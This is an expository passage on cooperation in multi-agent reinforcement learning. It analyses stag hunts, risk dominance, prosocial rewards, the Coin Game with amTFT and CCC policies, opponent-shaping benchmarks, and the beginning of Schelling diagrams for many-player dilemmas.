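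Game theorists can also build difficulty into the payoffs. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) have players choose programs and reduce each player's payoff according to the computation the program uses. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, in which standard theory predicts constant defection. Suppose both players use tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player can then gain only by defecting in the last round, which requires keeping count of the rounds. In a long enough game with discounting, even a small deduction for memory exceeds that gain, so tit for tat becomes an equilibrium.

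A similar penalty reproduces the reversal between Gathering and Wolfpack. In the earlier made-up version of Gathering, shooting earned 54 points more than collecting peacefully against a peaceful player and 53 more against a shooter. If a player with a small network loses 60 points by aiming, it does better to stay peaceful against either opponent. If a player with a larger network loses only 20, it does better to shoot.

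In Wolfpack the charge applies to pack hunting. A charge of 5 turns the Stag Hunt in the table above into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because R drops from 36 to 31, below the 33 that a lone wolf gets against a pack hunter. For a larger network that incurs no charge, the game is a Stag Hunt again.

So the claim that no adjustment of the payoffs can capture the difference is too strong. But the modeller has to know which policy's payoff to lower, and the original four numbers don't show that. The modeller has to learn from the games themselves that aiming is hard in Gathering and meeting up is hard in Wolfpack. The argument therefore works against a modeller who has only the matrix, but much less well against one who also studies what each policy requires.

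### Equilibria and learning

A fixed penalty for each program also leaves out the difficulty of learning. Halpern and Pass assume that the players already know every program's penalty and which program is best, whereas the wolves have to find out by trying. At the start of training, both wolves move at random. A wolf can stumble on the prey and learn to catch it alone, but it can learn the benefit of waiting only if its partner turns up. If the partner has already learned to hunt alone, the wolf has little chance to discover this benefit. Leibo and colleagues make the general point that cooperation may be difficult to learn with a partner bent on defecting.

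Even in a repeated matrix game, payoffs alone don't determine what learners will do. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports experiments that kept the payoffs and the discount factor fixed but varied how often agents tried a random action and how much they changed their estimates after each round. When agents acted at random 20% of the time, no runs ended in cooperation. Cooperation was more likely when agents acted at random less often and made smaller changes to their estimates.

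The three changes that Leibo and colleagues made to their agents therefore affect equilibria differently. Changing the discount factor can change which policies are equilibria, because returns in a Markov game depend on it. The size of the network and the store of experience are properties of the learner, so changing them doesn't change Wolfpack's equilibria if every policy is available.

Network size could still affect equilibria in a narrower sense. If a small network cannot represent a good pack-hunting policy, wolves with small networks are playing a more limited game, which may have different equilibria. If it can represent the policy but training didn't produce it, the wolves may not be at an equilibrium of either the limited game or the full one. One test would be to freeze one wolf's policy and train new partners with small and large networks against it for much longer. If a small-network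 partner eventually improved, that would show that the earlier training had not reached a best reply.

The experiment compared only two network sizes, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how far it continues as networks grow. A large enough network might learn to aim and to hunt in a pack equally easily. Differences in difficulty would then matter less, and agents might begin to behave alike in versions of the two games that have the same payoff matrix.

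## Markov stag hunts: the better outcome against the safer one

Some versions of Wolfpack are Stag Hunts, where fear is the only motive to defect. A Stag Hunt has one equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which neither does, and both players prefer the first. They may still end up in the second, because cooperating is the better choice only for a player who can count on the other to cooperate.

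Researchers have built several games with this structure in which hunters move around a small grid. In these games, called Markov stag hunts, hunting the stag or hunting a hare is a policy rather than a single choice.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for choosing between equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance accounts for players' uncertainty about what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

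In the Stag Hunt from the beginning, R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, hunting the stag earns 4p on average and hunting a hare earns 3p + (1 − p), so the stag is the better choice when p is above 1/2. Mutual stag is payoff dominant, but neither equilibrium is risk dominant, because both actions earn 2 on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either.

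If T rises from 3 to 3.5, hunting stag is better only when 4p > 3.5p + (1 − p), which means p above 2/3. Against the coin-tosser, hunting stag still has an expected payoff of 2, but hunting hare now has 2.25. Mutual hare is now risk dominant, although mutual stag gives each player four times the payoff.

For any Stag Hunt the threshold is

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

The numerator is fear. R − T is what a player loses by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag, which is greed with its sign reversed. Nobody receives T or S in either equilibrium, but both payoffs affect which equilibrium is safer.

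### Why learners play safe

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a simple model of learning to explain why players can settle on the safe equilibrium. Each player starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt the stag, takes the better action given that belief, and revises the belief after seeing what the other did. If both beliefs start above p*, both players hunt the stag, which strengthens their beliefs, so they keep hunting it. If both start below p*, the same process leads them to hunt the hare. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the learning rule.

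An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If the two players' starting beliefs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, both beliefs start above a threshold of 1/2 a quarter of the time and below it a quarter of the time. With a threshold of 2/3, both start above it in one case out of nine and below it in four out of nine.

Independent learners' estimates drift in much the same way, even though these learners don't hold explicit beliefs. With T = 3.5, a learner whose partner picks at random finds that hunting hares yields 0.25 more than hunting the stag, so it shifts towards hares, and its partner does the same. Once each hunts the stag only 40% of the time, hunting the stag yields 1.6 and hunting hares yields 2, so the gap has grown to 0.4.

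Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, derive an upper bound on the chance that agents reach mutual stag when they learn by policy gradient, a method that makes an agent more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. They assume that hare is risk dominant and that each agent's initial probability of hunting the stag is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The bound is 1 − p*², the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold p*.

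With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and a sucker payoff of −5, the threshold is 6/7 and the limit is about 27%. With a sucker payoff of −100, the limit is about 2%. Tang and colleagues also used a common form of policy gradient to train agents on four such games, with ten runs each. The agents rarely reached mutual stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

When the penalty is this large, an agent's random exploration can prevent a stag hunt that both agents want. If the sucker payoff is −100, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the partner also hunts it more than 99% of the time. A partner that intends to hunt the stag but picks one of the two actions at random 10% of the time will choose the hare 5% of the time, which is too often.

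Learners do much better when the threshold is 1/2. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), which uses payoffs of 5, 0, 3 and 2 that give this threshold, reports that three learning algorithms reached mutual stag in all 30 runs, while the others did not do so consistently. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), also with a threshold of 1/2, all the baseline pairs settled on the stag.

The outcome also depends on whether each agent accounts for its effect on its partner's learning. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) started agents from a 21 × 21 grid of policy combinations. Ordinary policy gradient reached mutual stag from 27.0% of these starting points. The share rose to 42.6% when each agent's updates accounted for how its behavior would change what the other learned.

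### What a grid adds

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, two agents move on a 5×5 grid with a stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant gets 1 point. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each gets 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. Each turn, the stag moves towards the nearer agent, but it can't catch one that keeps moving away.

The grid makes the high payoff hard to discover. In the matrix game, a partner that acts at random hunts the stag half the time. On the grid, a partner that wanders at random is on any particular square only about one step in 25. An agent that steps on the stag would then have company 4% of the time. If meeting the stag alone costs 2 points, stepping on it earns an average of

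0.04 × 5 − 0.96 × 2 = −1.72

The penalty would have to fall to about 0.2 for the agent to break even. Two trained agents may earn high rewards by hunting together, but an untrained agent mostly learns to avoid stags.

This estimate ignores the stag's movement, which Peysakhovich and Lerer say makes the problem worse. The stag chases the nearer agent, so that agent tends to meet it while the other is still elsewhere. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a stag that runs away, but the agents never learned to hunt it because they were so unlikely to step on it together while exploring.

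Movement also helps, because it reveals where a player is going. In the matrix game, a player who chose the stag is stuck with S if the partner chose the hare. On a grid, a hunter who sees the partner walk towards a hare may have time to turn back. If this raises S from 0 to 0.6 in the game with T = 3.5, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 0.44 and mutual stag becomes risk dominant.

A hunter that turns back in this way is following a single policy, like the wary neighbour at the well. Agents must learn to read their partner's movements before they can use such a policy, but early in training those movements don't indicate what the partner will do.

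### Changing what the agents want

Peysakhovich and Lerer's remedy is to make an agent prosocial, meaning that it learns from a mixture of its own reward and its partner's. If α is the weight on the partner's reward and 1 − α the weight on its own, the threshold becomes

p* = (P − S − α(T − S)) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

In the game with T = 3.5, a weight of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.43. Above a weight of about 0.29, hunting the stag is always better, because even when the hunt fails, the agent counts part of the 3.5 that its partner earned. A selfish partner's best reply to this reliable hunter is to hunt too, so one prosocial agent can increase the rewards of both.

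In the matrix experiments with two agents, making one prosocial helped nearly as much as making both prosocial. Coordination was harder in groups of five. When a central agent played with each of the other four, who did not play with one another, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the chances of agents hunting stag together. When everyone played with everyone, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort by any player limits what everyone earns, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

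On the grid, pairs of agents trained for 200,000 episodes. They coordinated less when the loss for hunting alone was larger. Prosocial rewards helped, but less than in the study's other grid games. Making only one agent prosocial brought little benefit, because that agent still met the stag alone during early training and learned to avoid it.

Tang and colleagues adapted the game and called it Monster-Hunt. Two agents that catch the monster together earn 5 points each, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an agent that eats an apple earns 2. They trained pairs of agents on versions of the game with these three numbers drawn at random between −5 and 5, rather than mixing the agents' rewards. They then tested each pair in the original game, chose the best, and trained it further on the original rewards.

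Some altered games were easier to learn from because apples were worthless and meeting the monster alone earned points. Agents in these games had no reason to avoid the monster, so they could discover what happened when both reached it at the same time. In one resulting policy, both agents went to a corner and waited for the monster. In a better one, they met first and then moved towards it together.

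After the final training, the agents consistently found the better policy and earned much more than agents trained by six other methods. One of those methods gave both agents the shared reward, which suggests that making agents prosocial isn't enough for them to find the better policy. The evidence is limited because Tang and colleagues ran each experiment with only three random seeds.

They used the same approach in Escalation, another game that Peysakhovich and Lerer had introduced. Two agents each get 1 point when they step onto a lit square together, and then a neighbouring square lights up. If one leaves, the other loses 0.9 points for every step of their streak so far. Looking only one step ahead, and counting 0 for leaving, an agent should continue when its partner will do so with probability above

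0.9L / (1 + 0.9L)

where L is the length of the streak. The threshold is 47% after one step and 90% after ten. The game has many equilibria, because the agents can agree to stop after any number of steps. When Tang and colleagues removed the penalty during training, the agents learned to keep the streak going, and that policy was also the best one in the original game.

One agent also learned to adapt to different partners in Monster-Hunt without being told which kind it had. It averaged 20.9 joint catches and 3.3 apples with a new partner that tried to hunt with it, and 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples with a new partner that only ate apples. An agent can therefore learn to recognise what its partner is doing and change its behaviour, at least when its training partners already have distinct habits.

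Researchers can also make agents more cautious about their partners. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained agents to give extra weight to bad outcomes that a partner might cause. In a Stag Hunt, this should raise the threshold for hunting stag, because a failed hunt counts for more. But on benchmark coordination games, the cautious agents performed competitively when paired with their training partners, and with other partners they performed much better than agents trained by methods based on Nash equilibrium.

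### People hunting with a program

Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, had six people each hunt in a grid maze with a computer partner. Two rabbits stayed in place, and either hunter could catch one alone for 10 points. The stag tried to escape, and the hunters earned 20 points each if they caught it by standing next to it on separate sides. The stag moved first, then the person, then the computer partner. The person lost a point every turn, and the round ended as soon as either hunter caught something.

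A person who went after the stag could end up with nothing if the program took a rabbit. One version of the program went for rabbits unless both hunters were already near the stag, while the other chased the stag even when a rabbit was close. Each person played 40 rounds, in blocks of ten that alternated between the two versions.

Yoshida and colleagues compared several models of how people chose their moves. A first-order player plans as if the others moved at random, a second-order player assumes its partner is first-order, and so on. Some models kept the player at one level throughout, while others had the player estimate the partner's level and adjust. The adjusting models fitted the moves much better. In a typical case, the person's estimated level was one above the partner program's level.

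Simulated pairs of low-order players went to the rabbit, while high-order pairs went to the stag. A first-order hunter expects no help because it assumes its partner moves aimlessly. An independent learner can't count on help early in training either, because its partner really is moving aimlessly. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* later reported simulations in which players also coordinated better in a Markov stag hunt when they modelled their partners in more depth.

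The human experiment was small, and the programs used fixed strategies. The experiment gives good evidence that people adapt to a partner's apparent intentions, but it doesn't show how often two people who are both adapting would catch the stag. People also knew the rules and the value of the stag before they started, so they didn't have to discover that value by accident.

### A dilemma or a coordination problem?

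Leibo and colleagues' definition counts a Stag Hunt as a social dilemma because fear alone is enough. Tang and colleagues call their games "temporal trust dilemmas", and *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) includes a grid stag hunt with many agents. The outcome supports this view, since each learner does what has worked best in its experience and both end up with 1 point when they could have had 4. An observer who saw only their returns would struggle to distinguish them from two players stuck in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

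Peysakhovich and Lerer separate stag hunts from social dilemmas because hunting together is already an equilibrium. Once each player expects the other to hunt, neither gains by leaving. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperation needs further support, such as repeated play in which each player can respond to the other's past defections.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes the Stag Hunt from the Prisoner's Dilemma by holding the partner's action fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player should defect whatever the partner does, but in the Stag Hunt the best action depends on the partner's, so the player has to predict what the partner will do. The same was true of the Stag Hunt that *Let's Dance Together* used to study cooperation between people. The safe option paid $7, while the joint option paid $10 if everyone chose it and nothing otherwise, so nobody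 could gain by staying out when the others joined.

Coordination problems can still be hard. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) classes its stag hunt as a coordination game and a separate public goods game as a dilemma. In the stag hunt, ten language models each choose between a hare, which pays 12, and the stag, which pays each of them 20 only if all ten choose it. If the other nine choose independently and are equally likely to choose the stag, that likelihood must be above 94% for the stag to be the better choice.

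*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) argues that judging a partner's intentions matters less in a Stag Hunt, since there is no exploiter to guard against. Its agent for inferring intentions had an advantage in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Stag Hunt. But the Stag Hunt in that test was mild, with a threshold of 1/2 and a payoff of 1 for hunting alone. If a player loses 100 points when a hunt fails, it has good reason to care whether its partner will turn up, even if the partner doesn't want to exploit it.

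The difference between a Stag Hunt and a social dilemma matters most when someone tries to improve the outcome. In a Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent can lead a selfish partner to hunt the stag, but Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma the partner may exploit the prosocial agent. In Monster-Hunt, agents trained on altered rewards kept hunting together after the original rewards returned. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the original rewards would give each agent a reason to defect again. The Stag Hunt is therefore better understood as a coordination problem, though it can leave a group as badly off as a dilemma would.

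Tang and colleagues' third game is harder to classify. It is a simplified version of *Agar.io*, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can surround prey more easily than one, but they have to stay close together, which lets the larger eat the smaller for a big immediate reward. Under ordinary training, agents began to hunt together occasionally, until one happened to attack the other. The reward for attacking made them more aggressive, and they eventually hunted apart.

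Over the next few steps, the larger player has a motive of greed, which a true Stag Hunt lacks. Over a whole episode, though, it may do better to leave its partner alive and keep hunting together. Whether it is tempted therefore depends on how far ahead it looks. Agents that first trained on altered rewards cooperated more often and earned 4.3 on average, compared with 2.8 for ordinary training with a bonus for exploring.

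## The Coin Game: a small sequential Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Coin Game, a player gains by cheating even when it is sure that its partner will cooperate, so trust alone can't sustain cooperation. This differs from the Stag Hunt, where a hunter who is sure of its partner has no reason to leave the stag. The Coin Game is simple enough to work out by hand, and researchers have mostly used it to test policies that cooperate only as long as the partner does.

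### The rules and their variants

Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player collects a coin by stepping on it and gets 1 point, whatever its colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the game as Coins in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018, first appeared in 2017). Their version uses a 5×5 board with at most one coin at a time. When there is no coin on the board, one of random colour appears with 10% probability at each step.

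Later versions change these details. The same two researchers moved the game to an 8×8 board in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017), and warned that the payoffs are not comparable with their earlier ones. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), a new coin appears after a player takes the previous one. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses a 3×3 board with a single coin that changes colour each time, so neither player can get a lucky run of colours. In *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library for multi-agent learning, the board wraps around at the edges and each coin reappears in the same colour. If both players reach a coin together, both collect it.

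The units differ too. Lerer and Peysakhovich report points per game, while Zhao and colleagues give the maximum in their version as a third of a point per step. A score of 0.3 could therefore be negligible in the first paper but close to the maximum in the second.

### What a coin is worth

Suppose that half the coins are red, that two players who both want a coin are equally likely to get it, and that walking takes no time. If both players cooperate, each collects only the coins of their own colour and averages 0.5 points per coin. If both defect, each takes half of all coins, which also earns 0.5 points per coin. But each defector loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of the defector's colour, which happens with a quarter of all coins, so each averages 0.

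If only red defects, it gets all the red coins and half of the blue ones, for an average of 0.75 points per coin. Blue gets the other half of the blue coins, a quarter of the total, and loses 2 points for each blue coin red takes, so it averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 points per coin.

| | Other takes only its own colour | Other takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only own colour** | R = 0.5 | S = −0.25 |
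| **Take every coin** | T = 0.75 | P = 0 |

These payoffs satisfy all four conditions for a social dilemma:

1. R > P, since 0.5 is more than 0.
2. R > S, since 0.5 is more than −0.25.
3. 2R > T + S, since 1 is more than 0.5.
4. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 0.25.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because, whatever the partner does, defecting adds 0.25 to a player's own average and takes 0.75 from the partner's.

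Small rule changes alter the temptation to defect. If taking a coin of the other colour earned 0.2 points instead of 1, and its owner still lost 2, T would fall to 0.55 and P to −0.2. Greed and fear would both fall to 0.05. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a learner would have only a fifth of the incentive to defect.

Letting both players collect a coin that they reach together has the opposite effect. When both step on a red coin, blue gets 1 point, while red gets 1 and loses 2. If every contested coin ended this way, T would be 1 and S would be −0.5, so greed and fear would double. The rule seems to matter little in practice, as Zhao and colleagues also use it and report very similar results when they split such coins evenly.

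Lerer and Peysakhovich estimated the payoffs with trained agents. Selfish agents came to grab every coin. Prosocial agents, which here gave both players' points equal weight, took only their own colour. The average scores over 1,000 games per pairing were:

| | Partner is prosocial | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial agent** | R = 68 | S = −56 |
| **Selfish agent** | T = 109 | P = 2 |

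The four conditions hold here too, but the lone cooperator does worse than the hand calculation predicts. Two prosocial agents who score 68 each must have collected about 136 coins between them. If a lone defector and a lone cooperator split the coins in the cooperator's colour evenly, the defector would score 102 and the cooperator −34. The actual scores are consistent with the defector taking about 61% of those coins, assuming the total number of coins was the same.

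This is likely because the prosocial agents trained alongside partners that left their coins alone, so they had little practice racing for coins. As in Gathering, the estimated fear may partly reflect a difference in skill. It is 58 points in the table, compared with 34 under an even split.

### Making the punishment fit the gain

Game theorists have long known that patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection, because the threat can make cooperation worthwhile for their partners. In the Coin Game, the punisher must also recognise defection, but a player who steps towards a coin of its partner's colour may not intend to take it.

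Ordinary learners don't reliably discover conditional policies, even in easier games. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could respond to both players' last moves, and every game began as if both had just cooperated. The agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best whatever the partner did, which removed the dilemma.

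They therefore assembled a conditional policy from separately trained parts. They call it approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, and it works as follows:

1. Before the game, train a selfish policy and a prosocial policy.
2. Begin with the prosocial policy. At each step, compare the partner's action with the one that the prosocial policy would have taken in its place.
3. If the two differ, simulate many continuations from the partner's actual action and many from the prosocial one, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average return is its gain from deviating.
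4. Add this gain to a running total, and keep cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
5. Once the total passes the threshold, use simulations to find how long a punishment must last to cost the partner more than it gained. Follow the selfish policy for that long, then clear the total and cooperate again.

Suppose blue takes a red coin and gains 1 point. If red punishes this and both players then go for every coin, blue averages 0 points per coin instead of 0.5. The punishment therefore cancels blue's gain after a little more than two coins.

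The simulations assume that blue cooperates from the next step onwards, so approaching the coin adds little to blue's estimated gain. Almost all of the gain comes from the step that takes the coin. For the same reason, amTFT tolerates a partner that takes an unusual route to its own coins.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that this policy makes cooperation the partner's best choice if three conditions hold. The estimates must be exact, and the selfish policy must be the partner's best reply during a punishment. In every state, the partner must also lose more than d*/γ when play moves from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, where d* is the most it can gain from a single deviation. Dividing by the discount factor γ accounts for the punishment starting one step late.

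In the Coin Game, d* is about 1 and Lerer and Peysakhovich use γ = 0.98, so permanent defection must reduce the partner's discounted return by more than about 1.02 points. If players collect a coin about every 13 steps, the reduction is about 1.9 points, which is enough. If they collected coins half as often, it would be about 0.96 points and the guarantee would no longer apply. A bigger or emptier board can therefore make cooperation harder to enforce, even with the same payoffs per coin.

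In the experiments, an amTFT agent got these average scores:

| Partner | amTFT agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial agent | 69 | 65 |
| Selfish agent | −14 | 32 |
| Another amTFT agent | 63 | 63 |

A partner facing amTFT thus earned about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. Against an unconditional cooperator, the same partner would have earned 109 by defecting and 68 by cooperating. Forgiveness lowered the amTFT agent's own score, which was −14 against the selfish agent, while another selfish agent would have scored 2. Each return to cooperation gives a defector another chance to exploit the agent, so Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making successive punishments harsher.

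They also tested a stricter policy that switches to defection permanently the first time the partner departs from the prosocial policy. Two such agents scored only 2 each, the same as two selfish agents, because harmless differences in movement triggered the punishment. To succeed, amTFT therefore needs to measure how much the partner gains from a deviation, rather than whether the partner's action looks different.

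A fixed selfish agent is a weak opponent because it can't search for ways around the punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also paired fixed policies with a new agent that learned from its own points. The learner learned to exploit a prosocial agent. It also learned to grab every coin when paired with a selfish agent, but slowly, because the selfish agent reached most coins first. With amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both players ended with higher scores than when the learner faced a selfish agent.

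The method relies on an obvious way to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work together and divide the gains in the same way, which is reasonable when each player has its own colour. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) includes a bargaining version with unequal players and separate coins for cooperating and for disagreeing. In this version, a player can punish the other by waiting, which prevents either from collecting a coin. Two players who want to cooperate could still punish each other because they expect different terms.

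### Judging by one's own score

Simulating the future after every suspicious move takes a lot of computation, and an agent can't do it without seeing what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer's alternative, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent cooperates if it has earned about as much as it would with a cooperative partner, and otherwise it defects.

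The agent again needs a prosocial and a selfish policy. In the simplest version, it compares its average reward with a threshold

(1 − α) × (average with a cooperator) + α × (average with a defector)

where both averages are what a cooperating agent would earn, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. With the hand-calculated payoffs and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.25) = 0.425 points per coin. Every coin that the partner steals costs the agent 3 points in all, 2 as a penalty and 1 that it would have collected. The agent therefore tolerates the loss of up to one in twenty of its own coins.

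Over a short game, this rule would often punish innocent partners. After 20 coins of random colour, a cooperating agent earns 10 points on average, and the threshold is 8.5. But there is a 25% chance that eight or fewer coins will be the agent's colour, which would put it below the threshold without any theft. Peysakhovich and Lerer allow for luck by simulating many games between cooperators and replacing the first average with a low percentile of the results. They also update the threshold at every step.

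In the long run, both players earn the mutual cooperation payoff if the partner always cooperates. A partner that keeps the agent's average payoff below the threshold earns no more than the mutual defection payoff. These guarantees hold only if the long-run averages don't depend on how the game started. A partner that has harmed the agent can regain cooperation sooner by letting the agent earn extra, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to giving flowers as an apology.

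In the Coin Game, CCC was as effective as amTFT, although it ignored what the partner's actions implied for the future. The two were compared in more detail in a modified version of the video game Pong. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so their combined total is highest if neither ever scores. In a risky version, the other player instead has a 10% chance of losing 20 points.

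| | CCC, standard | amTFT, standard | CCC, risky | amTFT, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a defector, minus score in mutual defection | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

The average harm is the same in both versions, but in the risky one a defector often does no visible damage for a long time. CCC then reacts too late, and its partner does better by defecting. amTFT uses expected losses, so it can respond before a large loss occurs. CCC is guaranteed to give good results only in the long run, and these matches lasted 1,000 steps. The Coin Game has no rare, large losses, so it could not have exposed this weakness.

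### What a good score shows

Other researchers have used the Coin Game to test agents that take account of their partner's learning. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent calculates how changing its own policy would affect its partner's next update, and chooses the change that gives it the highest reward after that update. Zhao and colleagues' POLA revises LOLA by limiting how much each update changes the agent's behaviour, rather than its network's parameters.

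The usual measure of cooperation is the share of collected coins that match the collector's colour. In tests, POLA agents had a larger share than LOLA agents and scored close to the maximum with each other. But an agent that never takes the other colour has a perfect share and can still lose 56 points to a defector, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's prosocial agents did. The share also doesn't depend on how many coins a player collects, so an agent that picks up one coin of its own colour and then stands still has a perfect share.

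Zhao and colleagues therefore also matched their agents with a fixed program that takes the shortest path to every coin. The POLA agents defected against it and scored close to 0, about the best possible. Since they cooperated with each other, this is good evidence of reciprocity. This test would not be enough by itself, because an agent that always defects also passes it. A match with an unconditional cooperator would also show whether the agent exploits a partner that never retaliates.

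LOLA agents quickly learned to defect in these experiments, but this doesn't directly contradict the original LOLA results. The original code always gave the coin to red when both players reached it at the same time, and Zhao and colleagues say that this and other bugs make those results impossible to reproduce. Their experiments also used a later version of LOLA, shorter games and a different network.

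Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, question whether the benchmark requires sophisticated behaviour at all. They studied opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to steer how its partner learns. Their method, Shaper, has a memory that lasts while the partner goes through many rounds of learning. They compared it with the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, and with M-FOS, an earlier method that has some. Each agent played with a partner that was learning from scratch, and the average scores per episode were:

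| Method | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| M-FOS, trained by an evolutionary method | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| Two ordinary learners | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The agent in The Good Shepherd could retaliate without remembering a theft because, as Khan and colleagues explain, the board often reveals what just happened. In their version, a collected coin reappears at once in the same colour. If both players are on the same square as a coin, they have almost certainly just raced for a coin that then reappeared beneath them, so one of them must have been trying to take the other's colour.

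Lerer and Peysakhovich had claimed the opposite, that players without memory can't maintain cooperation because the current state contains no information about past behaviour. The different rules probably explain the disagreement. In the original game, the next coin has a random colour and usually appears after a delay. By then the players have changed position, so the board contains little evidence of a theft. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to versions that replace coins immediately.

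Khan and colleagues also found that an experienced agent could stop a new partner from learning just by reaching every coin first. The partner's poor results are then weak evidence about any strategy for influencing it. The researchers recommend checking that a new player can learn against an ordinary trained agent. Such learning was easier when players had a view centred on themselves rather than a view of the whole board.

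The table also shows that a player's own score is a poor measure of cooperation. The Good Shepherd and Shaper scored highest by exploiting their partners, but M-FOS and its partner together earned over four times as much as either of those pairs. In a different grid game, where rewards depend on the mix of tokens players have collected, Shaper scored 22.4 and its partner 21.5, compared with 16.2 and 24.4 for the Good Shepherd and its partner. Memory appears to have been more useful there, since Shaper's own score and the pair's total were both higher, although its partner's score was somewhat lower.

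A more recent tournament gives further reason for caution. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce a learning rule intended to steer other learners. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule eventually led a partner that learned in the ordinary way to cooperate in 93% of rounds, while the agent using the rule cooperated in only 16%.

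In the Coin Game, the network learned a rule almost identical to REINFORCE, a standard form of policy gradient. Against the other methods, it scored 0.048 points per step and came third of five, behind Shaper and M-FOS. When each method played a copy of itself, however, the same rule came first among the tournament entrants, and another ordinary learner came third. A method can therefore rank highly in self-play without any attempt to influence its partner. The ranking is relative and covers only 16 episodes, so agents may also rank highly because they have not yet learned to steal efficiently.

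Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results. They excluded two methods that failed. M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than originally reported. Reciprocator passed with its released code but not with the formula in its paper, and its Coin Game result still raised a warning. Because the rules of the game also vary between papers, scores from separate papers are weak evidence about which method cooperates better.

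## Schelling diagrams: dilemmas with many players

A payoff table for two interchangeable players needs only four numbers, but the table grows quickly with the number of players. If each of five players either cooperates or defects, there are 32 combinations of choices. A full table lists five payoffs for each combination, or 160 numbers. For 20 players, it would hold about 21 million. For groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the table with a Schelling diagram, which comes from economics.

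The diagram comes from Schelling's (1973) *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a study of either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on what the others choose. Hockey players at the time played without helmets because the others did, though one player said nobody would mind a rule requiring everyone to wear them.

Schelling assumed that the players are identical and that only the number of others who cooperate matters, not which ones. Two curves then describe the game. C(x) is a player's payoff from cooperating when x of the others cooperate, and D(x) is the payoff from defecting. With five players, x runs from 0 to 4, so the game can be described with ten numbers instead of the 160 in a full payoff table.

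### Reading the curves

Suppose five farmers share an irrigation channel that silts up. Each farmer receives 0, 6, 9, 11, 12 or 12.5 when 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of them clean it, and cleaning costs a farmer 4. A farmer who cleans alongside x others gets the benefit of x + 1 cleaners, minus 4:

| Others who clean (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean, C(x)** | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 |
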